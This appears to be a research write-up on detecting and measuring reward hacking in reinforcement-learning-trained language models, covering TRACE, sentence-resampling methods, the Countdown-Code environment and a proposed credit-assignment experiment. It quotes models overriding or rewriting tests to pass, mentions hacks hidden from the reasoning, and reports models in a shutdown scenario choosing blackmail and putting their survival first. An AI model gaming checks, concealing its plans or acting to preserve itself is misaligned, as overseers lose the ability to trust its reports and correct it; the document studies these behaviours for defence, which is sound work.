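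TRACE can fail in several ways. If a model can answer an easy question without reasoning, or guess from a short list of options, it earns an early reward without hacking. If the policy already hacked before training, the threshold is too high. One small coding model stopped writing any reasoning after it found a loophole, so there was no reasoning to cut short. Wang and colleagues also expect that training against the score would teach models to hack only after a full chain of reasoning, though they didn't test this.

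A hack that takes a lot of work can also look like an honest solution, because the reward comes late. Text monitors may catch some of these hacks. When the researchers disguised a leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the model had to work it out in writing. The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught 65% of hacks when the leaked answer was given plainly and 96% when it was disguised as a three-step calculation.

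### Does a suspicious sentence change the outcome?

Suppose a flagged response contains the sentence "I could just override the test." The sentence may have led to the hack or only announced it. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure a sentence's effect by sampling 100 continuations that start just after it and 100 that start just before it. They keep only those in the second group whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, then compare the two groups' final answers. Because this filter depends on the sentence being tested, the method is acceptable for diagnosis but would bias credit used in training.

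In one example, a reasoning model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is one too many because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Expected accuracy fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer at that point didn't reveal the rise because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. TRACE could miss a plan to hack for the same reason if the plan takes several more steps to carry out.

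The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so testing every sentence this way takes around 30 million tokens per solution. It makes more sense to test only a few sentences that TRACE or a monitor has singled out.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a scenario in which an AI email assistant is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. The models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first, but these sentences mostly accompanied the decision to blackmail without causing it. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes/no outcome near even odds.

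A removed idea often comes back later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it no longer did. This method can exaggerate the effect of an announcement. If a model always announces a hack just before carrying it out, blocking every announcement also blocks every hack, even if the first announcement had no influence. Because the method can exaggerate effects, the small effect they found for survival sentences is more convincing, while the larger effect for planning sentences is harder to interpret.

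They also found that sentences written by hand or copied from another model usually had little effect on the outcome, while replacements sampled from the model itself had much larger effects. An investigator should therefore sample replacements from the model instead of writing them.

### A task with two rewards

To tell whether a decisive step is a hack, the investigator also needs to know whether the model did the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that records this exactly. The model has to combine a set of numbers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. It receives a solution file and a test file, and returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

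One puzzle is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10, which can be done with 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. After a few failed attempts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote, "To guarantee the test passes, we can override the test suite itself", and made the test always return True. A 3-billion-parameter model instead changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, and the 7-billion-parameter model was not one of them. Khalifa and colleagues then trained it to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, it hacked on 96% of puzzles. When they removed the hacks from the imitation data, it hardly hacked.

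*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used the same environment with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10% hacks in the imitation data. Ordinary training on the proxy reward led to hacking rates above 96%, regardless of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

They define the hacking rate as the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, which can undercount hacks. An attempt that solves the puzzle but returns a broken test file earns the true reward but not the proxy reward, so it cancels out a hack. They compute the true reward by running the returned solution file against the original test. If that test reads the target from the solution file, a model that changes the target would be counted as solving the puzzle. Checking each attempt against the original puzzle avoids both problems.

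### Comparing three credit rules

Researchers could use Countdown-Code to make the missing comparison between branch credit and broadcast credit on a hackable task. Running the environment takes little compute, as none of Khalifa and colleagues' experiments took more than 60 hours on two GPUs. Its rollouts are also easy to branch, because both files are part of the text and there is no machine state to restore.

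Every run should start from the same checkpoint, such as the 7-billion-parameter model after it has been trained to imitate the contaminated data. The runs would all train on the proxy reward and differ only in how they assign credit. The first would use broadcast credit without scaling. The second would use every-step credit, as in VinePPO, with each sentence as a step. The third would use masked resets from failed attempts, as in RRPO.

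A fourth run with broadcast credit and the true reward would show how well the model can do without the loophole.

The token budget has to include continuations and discarded attempts. Suppose a solution has five steps of 100 tokens, and the software samples three continuations from the prefix before each step. Scoring the solution then takes 4,500 tokens on top of the original 500, so with the same budget the broadcast run can sample ten attempts for each one under every-step credit. The extra attempts should go toward more updates, not larger groups, because group size alone can change when hacking starts. The experimenter should report results both per token and per update.

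Masked resets get harder to perform as hacking spreads. Once 96% of attempts pass, the software needs an average of 25 attempts to find a failure it can restart from. The experimenter should cap this search and record how many resets took place.

Three measurements on held-out puzzles would track the hacking: its onset, its peak rate, and the share of hacks that follow a planning sentence. Onset would be the point at which a model hacks in half of its attempts, the threshold Deng and colleagues use. A second threshold of 10% would cover models that never reach half.

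Labels for planning sentences should distinguish committing to a hack from only considering one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found that some sentences labelled as hacking only considered a hack, which the model sometimes went on to reject, so they kept only sentences that committed to one. They also found that sentences about hacking, or declining to hack, usually came just before a tool call. In Countdown-Code, the last sentence before the model writes the files is therefore a good decision point.

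Even careful labels will miss some hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models reasoned openly towards breaking the rules, but *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes cases where the code contained a hack and the reasoning either omitted it or presented it as legitimate. A drop in planning sentences could therefore mean that the model plans less or that it discloses less.

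### Scoring siblings by both rewards

At several checkpoints, the experimenter would freeze the policy and choose decision points by a rule fixed in advance. At each point, the software would sample one set of continuations from just before a sentence and another from just after it, then score every continuation with both rewards. With about 50 continuations in each set, the difference between the two sets' success rates would have a standard error of about 0.10 when both rates are near 50%.

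The table shows invented results for the puzzle with a target of 57, after the model has tried a few sums without success. Every correct solution is assumed to pass the returned test as well.

| Next sentence | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacks | Change in proxy | Change in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the sentence | 60% | 20% | 40% | – | – |
| "Try dividing 96 by 6." | 75% | 60% | 15% | +0.15 | +0.40 |
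| "Override the test." | 98% | 1% | 97% | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| "Look at how the test works." | 80% | 25% | 55% | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| "Remember the file format." | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0 |

A step that raises the proxy reward but not the true reward is a hack, or at least leads to one. In this example, the step is overriding the test, and training would reinforce it more strongly than the division that solves the puzzle.

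Reading the test raises both rewards, so it would pass under this rule. But most of the increase in proxy reward comes from hacks, whose share rises from 40% to 55%. The experimenter should therefore compare the share of hacks directly. As in the test-editing example, reading the test may be harmless in itself.

As hacking takes over, these differences shrink towards zero, so the hacking rates themselves matter more. TRACE should also work well at this stage, because a model that overrides the test can pass it without doing any arithmetic.

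### Reading the results

If policy gradient theory holds here, the credit rule should mainly affect noise, and the runs should start hacking after a similar number of updates. The table lists the main possible results and what to check before accepting an explanation.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs hack equally soon per update | The credit rule makes little difference beyond noise | Whether there were enough runs to detect a difference |
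| Every-step credit hacks sooner per update | Precise credit reinforces the hack faster | Whether it also hacks sooner per token |
| Every-step credit hacks later and solves more puzzles | Honest solving improved before the hack took over | Whether its updates were as large as the others' |
| Masked resets hack sooner | Endings that rescue failed attempts are mostly hacks | The share of hacks among successful endings |
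| Masked resets hack as often, but with fewer planning sentences | The model learned the hack without the plan before it | Whether the reasoning hides the plan |
| No run hacks | The policy never found the loophole | Whether a checkpoint with more hacks in its imitation data does |

Testing each rule takes several training runs because the onset of hacking varies so much. The results would apply most directly to obvious hacks within a single reply. An agent that spreads a hack over many turns could behave differently.

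### Correct answers reached by shortcuts

Countdown-Code has a reliable true reward because any valid expression solves the puzzle, however the model finds it. But on many science problems, a correct answer is only a sign that the model can do the reasoning.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model found them by taking the sixth root and testing nearby numbers, without using the number theory that the problem was meant to test. A panel of language models judged that shortcuts like this produced between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. Trial and error is an accepted method for some problems, so it doesn't always count as a shortcut.

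Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel caught only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts accepted. At those error rates, it would overcount shortcuts whenever they made up less than about 30% of solutions, and it flagged less than 30% of correct answers for ten of the eleven models. The error rates probably vary with the problems, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy ones, so the true figures could be higher or lower than those reported.

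Another of their experiments is better evidence that shortcuts inflate scores. On a set of hard maths problems, they told models not to use shortcuts and allowed the models to decline to answer. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

In the branch test, a step such as "guess a small value and check it" could raise both the proxy reward and the share of correct answers, so it would look like progress. To catch it, the test must also score whether each continuation used a valid method. Given the panel's error rates, a real difference of 0.50 between two branches on this score would appear as only about 0.22, so detecting it takes many more continuations than an exact check would.

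Coding has the same problem, even with hidden tests. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 150 attempts that passed the hidden tests despite containing a shortcut. Nearly all combined a working solution with special cases for the visible inputs. A failed hack is also easy to miss, because an agent that deletes one test and then fails another gets zero on both rewards, just as an agent that fails honestly does. In Countdown-Code, comparing the returned files with the originals would catch both a failed attempt to tamper with the test and a correct solution returned with an altered test.
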